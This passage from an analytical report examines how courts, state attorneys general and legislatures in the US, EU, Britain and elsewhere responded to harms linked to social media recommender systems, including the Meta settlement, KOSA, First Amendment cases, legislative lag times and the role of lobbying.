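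Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. A month after Meta settled, TikTok reached a similar agreement with Alabama shortly before a trial. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. An attorney general who can collect money from one company by reaching agreements with others has a financial reason to prefer the terms of those agreements to stricter ones. States might have sought the same terms without the extra money, since most had already sued several platforms.

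### The settlement and KOSA

KOSA deals with much the same complaints in a different way.

| | Meta settlement | KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Meta | Platforms that minors are likely to use |
| Main obligation | A fixed list of limits and features | Reasonable care in design to prevent listed harms |
| Time on the apps | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit | No fixed limit |
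| Recommender | Option to turn off personalisation | Option to turn off personalisation |
| Who checks | An independent auditor, the states and the court | Mainly the Federal Trade Commission |
| Duration | Five years for the time limits, or ten if rivals join | No end date |

The settlement sets stricter time limits than KOSA would, and it is easier to enforce because an auditor can check whether the apps shut at midnight. KOSA would reach every large platform, and its duty of care would apply to features not yet invented. Neither would change the default feed, whereas the proposed EU KIDS Act would change it for minors.

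The families suing Meta probably could not have won the time limits in Gonzalez Rogers's court, since she had held that Section 230 protected companies that failed to set them by default. But a defendant can agree to more in a settlement than a judge could order. Meta had warned in a court filing that penalties might reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts told the Associated Press that such a sum was unlikely or even impossible, but a much smaller one would still have given Meta a good reason to settle.

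### Terrorism and mass violence

Plaintiffs who blamed recommenders for violence did much worse. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015, sued Google because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The family of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google on similar grounds. Both families relied on a US law that lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism.

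The Supreme Court decided both cases on 18 May 2023. In Twitter v. Taamneh, it ruled unanimously that the companies had not knowingly assisted the Istanbul attack. The recommenders were "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and matched any video with anyone likely to watch it. Failing to remove the group's posts was not enough to make the companies accomplices. The Court then sent Gonzalez v. Google back to the lower court in a three-page opinion, saying that the family's claim seemed to fail for the same reason and that it did not need to consider Section 230.

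The ruling on assistance makes it hard to hold a platform liable under this law for a system that treats all content alike, even when terrorists benefit from it. But a claim of negligent design does not require proof that the company meant to help anyone. This is one reason the teenagers' lawyers had more success. Another is that their clients had used the products themselves, whereas the victims in Paris and Istanbul had been harmed by other people, who might have watched the videos anyway.

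Appeals courts have since disagreed about Section 230. In 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok after it recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died copying it. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a suit by the daughter of a pastor murdered by a white supremacist in Charleston in 2015. She argued that Facebook's recommender helped radicalise the killer, but the court held that Section 230 protects arranging other people's posts as part of publishing them. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal that October.

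In December 2021 Rohingya refugees filed a class action in California that sought at least $150 billion from Meta. They asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent of Section 230. A federal judge dismissed the case because they had sued too late. California normally allows two years for personal injury claims, and the UN mission had publicised Facebook's role in 2018. The documents Frances Haugen disclosed explained far more about the ranking, but they appeared only weeks before the refugees sued. Lawyers in Britain announced a parallel claim, but no court has decided whether Facebook's recommender contributed to the violence.

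A Kenyan case may get further. Abrham Meareg, whose father was murdered in Ethiopia in 2021 after Facebook posts identified and threatened him, is asking the courts in Nairobi to make Meta change its algorithm and pay into a fund for victims. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case, rejecting Meta's argument that only American courts had jurisdiction.

### The First Amendment

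When courts have blocked American laws, they have usually done so on First Amendment grounds, and most of the challenges came from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google. Its best-known case, Moody v. NetChoice, concerned the Texas and Florida laws on removing posts. In July 2024 the Supreme Court returned the challenges to both laws to the lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also wrote that a platform that chooses and ranks posts according to its own standards is expressing itself, much like a newspaper editor.

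The majority declined to decide an important question for recommenders, which is whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behavior and not to the company's own standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that an algorithm expresses anything if it merely guesses what each user will like. Real feeds respond to both user behavior and company standards, since platforms that rank by predicted engagement also push down posts they consider harmful.

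SB 976, California's law on children's feeds, comes closest of any American law to regulating ranking. NetChoice asked the courts to block it, but most of it has so far survived. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left the restriction on feeds standing because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. The court blocked an apparently milder rule, which hid like counts from children by default, on the ground that the state had less restrictive ways to protect their mental health.

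Courts have blocked California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the state probably could not make companies report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material and then plan to reduce the risk, because this pressed them to judge and police speech. A district judge blocked the rest of the code in March 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act relies on similar reports to regulate recommenders, so an American copy of it would have trouble in court.

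Age limits on social media have had mixed results in court. In 2025 federal judges struck down the Arkansas and Ohio laws that required parental consent. That August the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14. The Supreme Court had made such laws easier to defend that June, when it upheld a Texas requirement for age checks on pornographic websites, but it has not ruled on whether a state can keep minors off ordinary social media.

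These rulings are the basis of the strongest legal objection to the Meta settlement. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials press a company to restrict speech they could not lawfully restrict themselves. The settlement requires Meta to hide like counts by default, as the blocked California rule did. It also requires Meta to work out every user's age, which makes it harder for adults to use the services anonymously. Kosseff argues that, to end a lawsuit, Meta can give up its own rights but not those of its users.

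In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a New York regulator could not use threats of enforcement to make financial companies stop doing business with the National Rifle Association. In the Meta case, by contrast, the states had public evidence, a lawsuit that had survived for almost three years, and a judge who reviewed the terms. Companies also often settle with governments. Still, when both sides want a settlement, nobody in the courtroom has much reason to speak for the users, and Kosseff's argument about anonymity deserves a fuller answer than the agreement's promises to limit data collection.

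### Litigation as regulation

The case for litigation is that attorneys general obtained in under five years what Congress still has not. KOSA's sponsors introduced it three months after the states opened their investigation. An attorney general can sue without a majority vote or a committee chair's consent, and can gather evidence that Senate hearings rarely get. In the litigation, Democratic and Republican officials also agreed on terms that their parties' members of Congress were still arguing about.

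It can also be expensive for the company. Meta's guaranteed payment of $12.2 billion is slightly more than the maximum Digital Services Act fine based on its 2025 revenue. But Meta can spread the payments over ten years, so even the full $17.1 billion would cost it less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year.

Lawsuits work best against a rich defendant with a lot to lose. A small app that teenagers move to after their two hours on Instagram may not have enough money to be worth suing, and a foreign one may ignore the judgment. A statute can bind such companies before they have hurt anyone, though enforcing it against them is also difficult.

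Victims must also be able to reach a court in time. Parents, school districts and nearly every attorney general in the country acted for American teenagers, while the Rohingya had volunteers and a few law firms. The Rohingya's American case failed because the deadline for suing passed while they were living in refugee camps.

Relying on internal records may weaken future cases most, because the Facebook Files gave companies a reason to avoid candid research. The deception claims depended on the difference between what Meta's researchers wrote and what executives told the public. A company would be harder to sue if it had no such research, or if its lawyers supervised the studies and could claim attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret. At the hearing where she approved the settlement, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege. The auditor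 who will check Meta's compliance can see only unprivileged records, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

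## How long the responses took

The EU signed the DSA 22 months after the European Commission proposed it and 13 months after the first Facebook Files article. The act looks like ordinary European lawmaking if the response is timed from the proposal, but like a quick reaction to a scandal if it is timed from the article. Comparing the speed of responses therefore requires fixed rules about which events mark the start and end of each one.

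### Three starting points and four end points

The lag between a harm and the response to it can start at the harm itself, at the first public record documenting it, or when the harm becomes widely known. It can end when someone proposes a bill, when the bill becomes law, when companies must comply, or when a regulator or court first imposes a penalty or makes a commitment binding. The table gives each lag in completed months. A plus sign marks a step that had not happened by 5 December 2026, so the number is a minimum.

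| Case | Clock starts at | First bill | Enactment | Application | First penalty, binding commitment or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, any country | Harm, August 2017 | 111+ | 111+ | 111+ | 111+ |
| | Publicity, March 2018 | 104+ | 104+ | 104+ | 104+ |
| | Documentation, August 2018 | 99+ | 99+ | 99+ | 99+ |
| YouTube, US federal | Documentation, February 2018 | 20 | 106+ | 106+ | 106+ |
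| | Publicity, March 2018 | 19 | 104+ | 104+ | 104+ |
| | Harm, March 2019 | 7 | 92+ | 92+ | 92+ |
| Facebook Files, EU | Harm, January 2018 | 35 | 57 | 67 | 78 |
| | Documentation and publicity, September 2021 | Already proposed | 13 | 23 | 34 |
| Facebook Files, US federal | Harm, January 2018 | 45 | 106+ | 106+ | 103 |
| | Documentation and publicity, September 2021 | 1 | 62+ | 62+ | 59 |
| Teenagers, Britain | Harm, November 2017 | 51 | 71 | 92 | 94 |
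| | Publicity, January 2019 | 37 | 57 | 78 | 80 |
| | Documentation, September 2022 | Already introduced | 12 | 33 | 36 |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. For YouTube, the harm is the Christchurch attack, because it is the only one of these events that an official inquiry has connected with the site. For the Facebook Files, it is the ranking change of January 2018. For Britain, it is Molly Russell's death, which was followed by her father's BBC interview and the inquest.

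The last column mixes large and small events. The American entry is the states' settlement with Meta, which did not need a new federal law. The EU entry is TikTok's promise not to bring back rewards for watching videos. The British entry, which had nothing to do with recommenders, is a £20,000 fine that Ofcom imposed on the forum 4chan in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information.

### The Facebook Files, date by date

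The Wall Street Journal published its first article on 13 September 2021. The EU signed the DSA 13 months later, on 19 October 2022. State attorneys general sued Meta on 24 October 2023, 25 months after the article, and settled on 26 August 2026, 59 months after it, as Bomey (2026) reported in *Meta agrees to massive settlement with states over child safety*. By 5 December 2026, more than 62 months after the article, Congress still had not passed a law on recommenders.

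Europe's response looks slower if measured from 15 December 2020, when the Commission proposed the DSA. The act was passed 22 months after the proposal, began to apply to the largest platforms after 32 months, and led to its first binding commitment after 43. The leak came nine months after the proposal.

The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among the largest technology companies, on the same day as the DSA. The Facebook Files had much less to do with competition, yet the EU signed the Digital Markets Act five weeks before the DSA. The DSA might have taken even longer without the leak, but nothing in the dates suggests that the scandal sped it up.

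The choice of end point also affects the comparison between Europe and America. The Commission's preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook came 57 months after the leak and less than seven weeks before the American settlement, but only the settlement was binding. If only a final decision on how a feed ranks posts counts as the end point, the European lag is also at least 62 months.

### Choosing where to start

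The British law took 12, 57 or 71 months, depending on whether one counts from the inquest, the BBC interview or the death. The right starting point depends on the question. The interview is probably best for judging how quickly Parliament responded to public pressure, but the death or an even earlier date is better for judging how long children were exposed in the meantime.

The start date is most uncertain for gradual harms. In Myanmar, the lag could be counted from the Mandalay riots of July 2014, which would raise the minimum from 111 months to 149. Facebook's staff had written about Instagram and body image by 2019, so the company had documented the harm at least 20 months before the public knew of it. YouTube's effect on its viewers has no starting date. Using Christchurch puts the harm a year after the publicity, which cannot be right because critics were already complaining about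 it in 2018.

People who write about laws also tend to choose the start date after they know the result, and they can usually find a recent event to credit. This makes lags look shorter than they are. Australia's age limit came 8 months after *The Anxious Generation*, the book that helped to prompt it, but 38 months after the leaked Instagram research appeared.

### Cases that have not finished

Some countries and scandals have not yet produced a law, so only a minimum response time is known for them. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. Leaving them out makes legislatures look faster than they are, just as leaving out patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends would make a disease look deadlier than it is.

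The enactment column shows how large the error can be. Counting from publicity, only two of the five cases have finished: the DSA after 13 months and the British act after 57. Their average is 35 months. The other three had waited at least 104, 104 and 62 months. Even if all three laws had passed on 5 December 2026, the average for the five cases would have been

(13 + 57 + 104 + 104 + 62) / 5 = 68 months.

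The average for the finished cases is therefore about half the lowest possible average for all cases. It also depends on the cutoff date. In November 2022 it would have been 13 months, because only the DSA had passed. The average tends to rise over time because slow cases are added later.

One common correction is to assume that laws arrive at a constant rate and divide the total time waited by the number of laws. This gives 340 / 2 = 170 months, or about 14 years. With only two laws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about four years to more than a century, so the figure is nearly useless as a forecast. The constant rate is also doubtful, because if public attention fades as Anthony Downs described, a law becomes less likely each year and some of these cases will never lead to one.

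Three of the five cases still had no law 57 months after the publicity. Even without the assumption, the median lag is therefore at least 62 months, whatever happens in the unfinished cases.

These five cases are not a random sample, and the two American ones both depend on Congress, so one statute could end both. The five also leave out two fast Australian laws, with lags of 0 months after Christchurch and 8 after *The Anxious Generation*. Adding them cuts the average for finished cases to about 20 months and the minimum average for all seven to about 50. It also makes the distortion worse, because fast cases are nearly always finished ones. If the DSA also counted as the response to YouTube's critics, since it binds YouTube, the finished average in the original five would rise to 42 months and the minimum average for all five would fall to 58.

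### How fast legislatures usually work

The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* gives the average time from the Commission's proposal to the signing of the law for 2019 to 2024. The average for all laws was 20 months. Excluding urgent procedures, it was 24 months overall and 20 months for laws agreed at first reading, the earliest stage at which the Parliament and national governments can settle a text. The DSA was agreed at first reading and took 22 months, slightly longer than the average for such laws. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found that laws agreed at first reading in the previous term took 18 months on average, so the DSA was not slow or fast by older standards either.

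The regulation on terrorist content took 31 months. It went through a longer route, in which the Parliament adopts its position before the negotiations end and national governments then adopt theirs. Laws on this route averaged 39 months. The attacks in Christchurch, France and Vienna may have helped the regulation pass faster, but nearly all the other laws in the group were budget programmes delayed by an election and the pandemic, and those delays raised the average.

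The EU can act much faster through its urgent procedures, which took 1.7 months on average. The Parliament used them mainly for Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and no recommender law went through one. If the EU KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, takes the usual 20 to 24 months, the EU will sign it between May and September 2028.

The European averages cover only finished cases. They leave out 43 proposals that the Commission withdrew during the term and a social security proposal from 2016 that was still blocked in 2024. They are a fair standard for the DSA, which passed, but not for a bill that may never pass.

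For the US Congress, the share of bills that become law is a more useful baseline than the average time they take to pass. Members of the 2023–24 Congress introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) for the first year and its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) for the second. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 34 laws for the first year and 240 for the second, a total of 274, or 1.7% of the measures introduced.

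The 118th Congress enacted fewer laws than any other since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). The previous five Congresses averaged 355 laws, and those in the 1950s averaged about 828, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024).

The percentage also understates how many ideas become law. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) traces text from failed bills into larger ones. None of the 59 bills that Representative Don Bacon sponsored became law under its own number, but other laws absorbed much of the text of 11 of them. Sponsors of children's safety measures tried the same route in 2026 through the annual defence bill. One member also inflated the denominator by introducing 521 funding bills on a single day, but counting these as one bill still gives 1.7%.

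From 2019 to the start of 2025, members of Congress introduced or reintroduced at least 13 bills on recommenders. If each had an independent 1.7% chance of passing, the probability that all 13 would fail was about 80% (0.983¹³). Their failure is therefore weak evidence that Congress treated recommenders worse than other subjects. The real chance of failure was probably higher, because routine bills, such as those that name post offices, pass more easily than contested ones.

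The base rate explains less about the failure of KOSA, which the Senate passed almost unanimously in July 2024. Still, most bills that passed one chamber in that Congress did not become law. The Senate passed 275 of its own bills, and about 90, roughly a third, became law. The House passed 660 of its own, and just over a quarter became law. KOSA had much more support than most bills, so its failure is more surprising than these rates suggest.

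### Fast, narrow laws and slow, broad ones

The only laws in this record that clearly passed faster than usual came from national parliaments. In 2019 Australia passed a law on violent videos 20 days after the Christchurch attack, and the bill took only two days to get through parliament. In 2024 parliament passed the age limit in eight days. Each law imposed one main requirement on companies and did not regulate how they rank posts.

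The DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act cover many harms and many kinds of services, and they give regulators large new powers. The British bill spent 19 months in Parliament after years of preparation. Brazil's law is also broad. It came six weeks after the video that caused the outcry, but, like the US drug law of 1938, it took much longer when measured from the first bill.

Australia passed its 2019 and 2024 laws too quickly for much consultation. No committee examined the 2019 bill, which requires companies to remove recordings "expeditiously" but sets no time limit in hours. Witnesses would almost certainly have asked about this. In 2024 the committee staff could not have read the 15,000 submissions properly in the days before the vote. Parliament also voted nine months before the government's trial of age-checking technology reported. Ministers first said that YouTube would be exempt,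 then reversed this in July 2025. Officials had a year to settle such questions before the 2024 law applied, but by then legislators could no longer easily reject the idea.

A longer process does not always improve a law. The DSA's negotiators widened the definition of a recommender system, but they also dropped the plan to turn profiling off by default.

The original harm also continues during the delay. A child who was 12 when Ian Russell spoke to the BBC in January 2019 had turned 18 by July 2025, when platforms in Britain first had to filter material about suicide and self-harm out of children's feeds.

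## Which features of a harm went with legislation

Some of these harms led to a law within weeks, and others have led to none in more than nine years. If the cases with laws shared a feature that the others lacked, that feature might help predict which future harms legislators will act on. Theories of policy change and the case histories suggest ten possible features, including the number of deaths and the strength of the opposing lobby.

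### The four cases side by side

In this kind of comparison, researchers list the features, score every case on each one, and discard any feature that was present in a case where no law followed or absent from a case where one did. They should make the list before scoring, because any two scandals differ in many ways, and someone who chooses features afterwards will find one that seems to explain the result. The table scores each case at about the time it became widely known.

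| Feature | Myanmar | YouTube | Facebook Files | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Thousands | 51 in Christchurch | None clearly linked | Individual suicides, no reliable total |
| Evidence that the recommender caused the harm | Weak | Weak | Moderate for anger in feeds | Moderate for social media, weaker for the feed |
| Child victims | Yes, but rarely the focus | Few | Yes, in the Instagram research | Yes |
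| Victims vote where the company can be regulated | No | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Named families campaigning | Few | Few, mostly in court | None at first | Many |
| Proof that the company knew | Strong on hate speech, weak on ranking | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Bill already drafted | No | EU, on removal only | EU and Britain | Britain and Brazil |
| Cross-party support | Untested | Strong for removal, weak for feeds | Strong in the EU | Strong |
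| Constitutional limits | Strong in the US | Strong in the US | Strong in the US | Strong in the US |
| Lobbying against | No bill to oppose | Hardly any bill to oppose | Heavy | Heavy |
| **Law that followed** | None | Removal laws only | The DSA, proposed earlier | National and state laws |

The number of deaths explains little about which harms led to legislation. The case with thousands of deaths produced no law, while a case with no deaths clearly linked to it came just before the DSA. Child victims, victims who can vote, proof of what the company knew and a ready bill all fit the outcomes better. Constitutional limits were the same in every case, so they cannot explain why the cases differ, though they may explain differences between countries.

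A good fit across four cases is weak evidence. A feature unrelated to legislation, with a 50% chance of being present in each case, would still match all four outcomes one time in 16. With ten such independent features, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. The real features also tend to occur together, since children in rich countries have parents who vote, campaign and sue. The cases overlap too, because the Instagram research belongs to two of them, and anyone who scores the cases already knows how they ended.

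Four cases can still disprove a claim that some feature always leads to a law, or that no law passes without it. Other cases can too, and the most useful are grave harms that led to little legislation and laws that followed no comparable scandal.

### Ethiopia and India

The Ethiopian case resembles Myanmar's in many ways, but there is better evidence of what Facebook knew about its ranking. The war in the northern region of Tigray, from November 2020 to November 2022, may have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Most died from the fighting, hunger or lack of medical care, and nobody has a credible estimate of how many died because of posts on Facebook.

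The killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, is well documented. On 9 and 10 October 2021, a Facebook page with 50,000 followers published photographs of him, gave his home address and accused him of supporting the Tigrayan forces. Some commenters urged readers to act quickly (Gathimba 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). His son Abrham reported the posts immediately. Gunmen shot Meareg at his gate on 3 November, and Facebook removed the posts eight days later.

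Amnesty International (2023) published the son's account alongside evidence from Facebook's internal documents. A 2020 document contained the warning that "current mitigation strategies are not enough" in Ethiopia. A 2021 document suggests that Mark Zuckerberg stopped protective measures in high-risk countries because they might have interfered with the engagement metric. Meta disputed Amnesty's findings.

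Ethiopia already had a law on online hatred. Since March 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hate Speech and Disinformation Prevention and Suppression Proclamation*, platforms have had to remove such content within 24 hours of a notification. If Abrham Meareg's reports counted as notifications, Facebook missed the deadline by about a month. The law followed ethnic clashes that the government was quick to blame on viral speech, and *Understanding Ethiopia's Hate Speech Law, Protecting Freedom of Expression* (Abebe, 2024) describes concern about its criminal penalties. The law covers the removal of content but not its ranking, and the war does not appear to have led to a law on ranking anywhere.

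The son's lawsuit was due back in Kenya's High Court on 12 November 2026, almost four years after he filed it. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. Kenya, whose courts could hear the case, therefore had an economic reason to keep Meta happy, while the victims lived in another country.

The victims of the Indian lynchings did live in a country with power over Facebook, which owned WhatsApp. In 2017 and 2018, mobs killed about 30 people after rumours spread on WhatsApp that strangers were kidnapping children. One widely shared clip was from a Pakistani child-safety video, edited to look like a real abduction. In July 2018, villagers in Rainpada, in the state of Maharashtra, beat five men to death.

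WhatsApp labelled forwarded messages and stopped Indian users from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once. The same month, India's Supreme Court asked parliament to consider a separate offence of lynching. Parliament didn't create one until 2023, for mob murders motivated by the victim's identity, such as caste or community. The law punishes the killers but requires nothing of platforms. In 2021 the government issued rules that large messaging services must be able to trace the first sender of a message when a court or an authority orders it. WhatsApp challenged the rule in court, arguing that it would break the encryption that keeps messages private.

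The Indian government cited the lynchings when it first proposed tracing messages, but it also had other reasons for wanting more control over online speech. In early 2021 it was arguing with Twitter over posts about farmers' protests. As in Myanmar, the state used its powers mainly to identify users. The Indian case also complicates the argument about recommenders, because WhatsApp did not rank the messages and people forwarded the rumours by hand.

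### China's algorithm rules and the TikTok law

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, almost 18 months before the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms. The country's internet regulator had published a draft on 27 August 2021, 17 days before the first Facebook Files article. Under the rules, companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must not use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Services that can sway public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator.

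As written, the Chinese duty goes further than its equivalent in the DSA, which covers only the largest platforms. The Chinese rules were nearly four years old when *Can platforms’ algorithms be regulated effectively, or at least practically?* (Figueiredo, 2025) described engagement-driven algorithms as the next frontier of online safety policy.

In 2020 a Chinese magazine described how delivery apps pushed riders to break traffic laws to meet deadlines set by software. China's rules on algorithms include an article on the pay and hours of such workers, which may well be a response to the scandal. But the rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values", which injured users had not asked for. The regulator issued the rules during a wider campaign to control technology companies, and it didn't need a vote in parliament or have to fear that a court would strike them down. Outsiders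 have little way to check how strictly it enforces them.

The US law on TikTok's ownership passed quickly. Members of the House introduced it on 5 March 2024, and President Joe Biden signed it seven weeks later, after Congress attached it to a foreign aid package. It gave ByteDance until January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business or see the app removed from US app stores. It also barred the buyer from cooperating with ByteDance on running a recommendation algorithm. The law therefore restricts who may control one recommender, but it does not regulate how it ranks videos.

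Supporters of the TikTok law feared that China's government would collect Americans' data or secretly alter what they saw. There was some evidence for the fear about data, since ByteDance had admitted in 2022 that employees had obtained data on American journalists. The U.S. government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because of the risk to data and did not decide whether the risk of manipulation would also have justified it.

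Congress acted on an undocumented recommender harm after failing for years to act on several documented ones. Members of both parties distrusted China, party leaders wanted the bill, and it was attached to legislation that had to pass. Serious constitutional objections did not stop it.

President Donald Trump delayed enforcement by extending the deadline in a series of executive orders, and he brokered a sale to investors including Oracle and Silver Lake, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, considers the delay a defiance of Congress and the Supreme Court.

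### The same leak in four capitals

Legislators in Brussels, London, Canberra and Washington could all read the Facebook Files on the same day, and Frances Haugen testified in person to committees in three of those capitals. Because different governments had the same evidence, the leak is the closest thing to an experiment in the record.

| | Before the leak | Who controls the agenda | Afterwards |
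|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | DSA proposed in December 2020 | The Commission alone proposes laws | DSA signed in October 2022 |
| London | Draft online safety bill published in May 2021 | A government with a majority | Act passed in October 2023 |
| Canberra | Online safety law passed in June 2021 | A government with a majority in the lower house | No law on feeds; age limit passed in November 2024 |
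| Washington | No comparable bill | Leaders of two chambers, and 60 votes in the Senate | No federal law |

The EU and the UK, the two places with a suitable draft, both passed their laws. That fits the expectation that harms speed up or alter laws already in progress, but whether a place had a draft was not a matter of chance. The European Commission and the British government had each committed to legislation before publishing a text, and each had the power to keep it moving. An American bill can have a sponsor, a full text and wide support without anyone being obliged to hold a vote.

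Australia is harder to explain. It had just passed a law on removing abusive material, which may have reduced the pressure for another. In October 2021, weeks after the leak, the government published a draft privacy bill that would have required parental consent for social media users under 16, but never introduced it. A different government passed the age limit three years later, after a press campaign and with an election approaching. The leak alone was not enough to produce a law, even though the government could have passed one in a few weeks, as it had after Christchurch.

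Constitutional limits explain less about Congress's inaction than the companies' defenders suggest. The First Amendment binds state legislatures too, and many of them passed laws on minors and social media anyway. It helps explain why courts blocked some of those laws, but not why Congress passed none. Section 230 is an ordinary statute that Congress can amend. Opponents can still use constitutional arguments before a vote. Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026) reports that digital-rights groups raised First Amendment objections to age checks in the House's children's safety package.

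American bills also get tied to other disputes. The House package combined 14 earlier proposals, and the White House wanted Congress to override some state AI laws at the same time. Children's safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how far to go, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Attaching the TikTok law to foreign aid had got it passed, but linking children's safety to a contested argument about AI gave more people a reason to object.

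Another difference, not on the list of ten, is whether the regulated company is foreign. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube are American, so the EU, the UK and Australia were regulating foreign companies, while Congress would have been regulating some of its own country's most valuable businesses. When Congress did act against a recommender, its owner was Chinese. China is a clear exception, since its rules fall mostly on Chinese companies, and US state attorneys general have pursued Meta harder than anyone else has. The pattern is plausible, but it was found after seeing the results, which a fixed list should prevent, so it needs testing on other industries.

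### What lobbying can explain

Technology companies spend heavily on lobbying in Washington and Brussels. Issue One counted $71 million in US federal lobbying by eight companies in 2025. Meta spent a record $26.29 million of that and hired 89 lobbyists, about one for every six members of Congress. In the first half of 2026, 11 companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million, 10% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). In Brussels, the digital industry's spending rose from €97 million in 2021, during the DSA negotiations, to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

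These figures cover the companies' lobbying on all issues. Meta's disclosures for late 2025 list children's safety bills along with AI regulation and chip exports, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), and the forms do not divide the money by bill. The totals for Brussels and Washington count different sets of companies, but they are close enough that spending alone is unlikely to explain why only Brussels passed a law.

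Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, found that money is a poor guide to who wins a policy dispute. They chose 98 national policy issues in the US at random, conducted more than 300 interviews and collected data on over 1,200 organisations. For each issue they compared the combined resources of the rival sides. The richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how they measured resources. They explain this partly by the fact that wealthy companies often recruit poorer citizens' groups into their coalitions, and that a strong push by one side brings out the other.

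One of their cases closely resembles KOSA. In 2000 telephone companies wanted to abolish a tax on phone bills. They had money, consumer groups on their side and no organised opponents. The House passed the repeal with two votes against, but the Senate's leaders had other priorities and the bill died. So a lopsided vote in one chamber doesn't show that a lobby killed the bill in the other.

The study leaves room for some influence, however. After exclusions, it could compare richer and poorer sides on at most 65 issues, so few that a true advantage of 60 to 40 could easily be mistaken for an even split. More important, platforms usually need only to prevent change. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the book that grew out of the project, found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, which favors those who want to keep existing law.

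Evidence from a climate bill suggests that companies can reduce a bill's chance of passing by lobbying against it. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for and against the Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped US carbon emissions. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, uses share prices to estimate what each company stood to gain or lose, and reports that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Companies likely to lose from the bill spent less than the likely winners but had more effect.

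Those odds can be applied to KOSA as a rough estimate. A bill with a 55% chance of passing in each Congress would fail three times in a row about 9% of the time (0.45³), and one with a 42% chance would do so about 20% of the time (0.58³). Lobbying of this strength would roughly double the chance of three failures, but they would still be unlikely. The calculation assumes that the chances in each Congress are independent and that a climate bill is a fair model for KOSA, and neither is quite true. It suggests that lobbying probably contributed to KOSA's failure but was not the only cause.

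Lobbyists may have more influence over a bill's content than over whether it passes. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) examined all the federal energy legislation from one Congress and found that lobbying spending had a very small effect on whether a measure passed. Companies still earned an average return of over 130% on that spending, because a small change in the odds of a valuable policy is worth a lot. A shorter version, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, leaves the effect on the content of bills to future research.

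The House and Senate children's safety bills differed in content. Meta opposed the Senate bill, while X and Apple endorsed it after its sponsors made some changes, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House bill has no duty of care, and Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, alleged that it was a "false flag operation by Meta". Issue One also alleges that Meta tried to add a clause to the Senate bill that would have protected the industry from lawsuits over children's safety and privacy.

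Other researchers think organised money has more influence. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the Baumgartner study with work by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Across more than 2,000 policy questions, Gilens and Page found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted outcomes substantially better than public opinion did. That may help explain why popular children's safety measures stall. But ByteDance lost on the TikTok law in a year when it spent a record $10.4 million on lobbying.

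### The hardest case for each explanation

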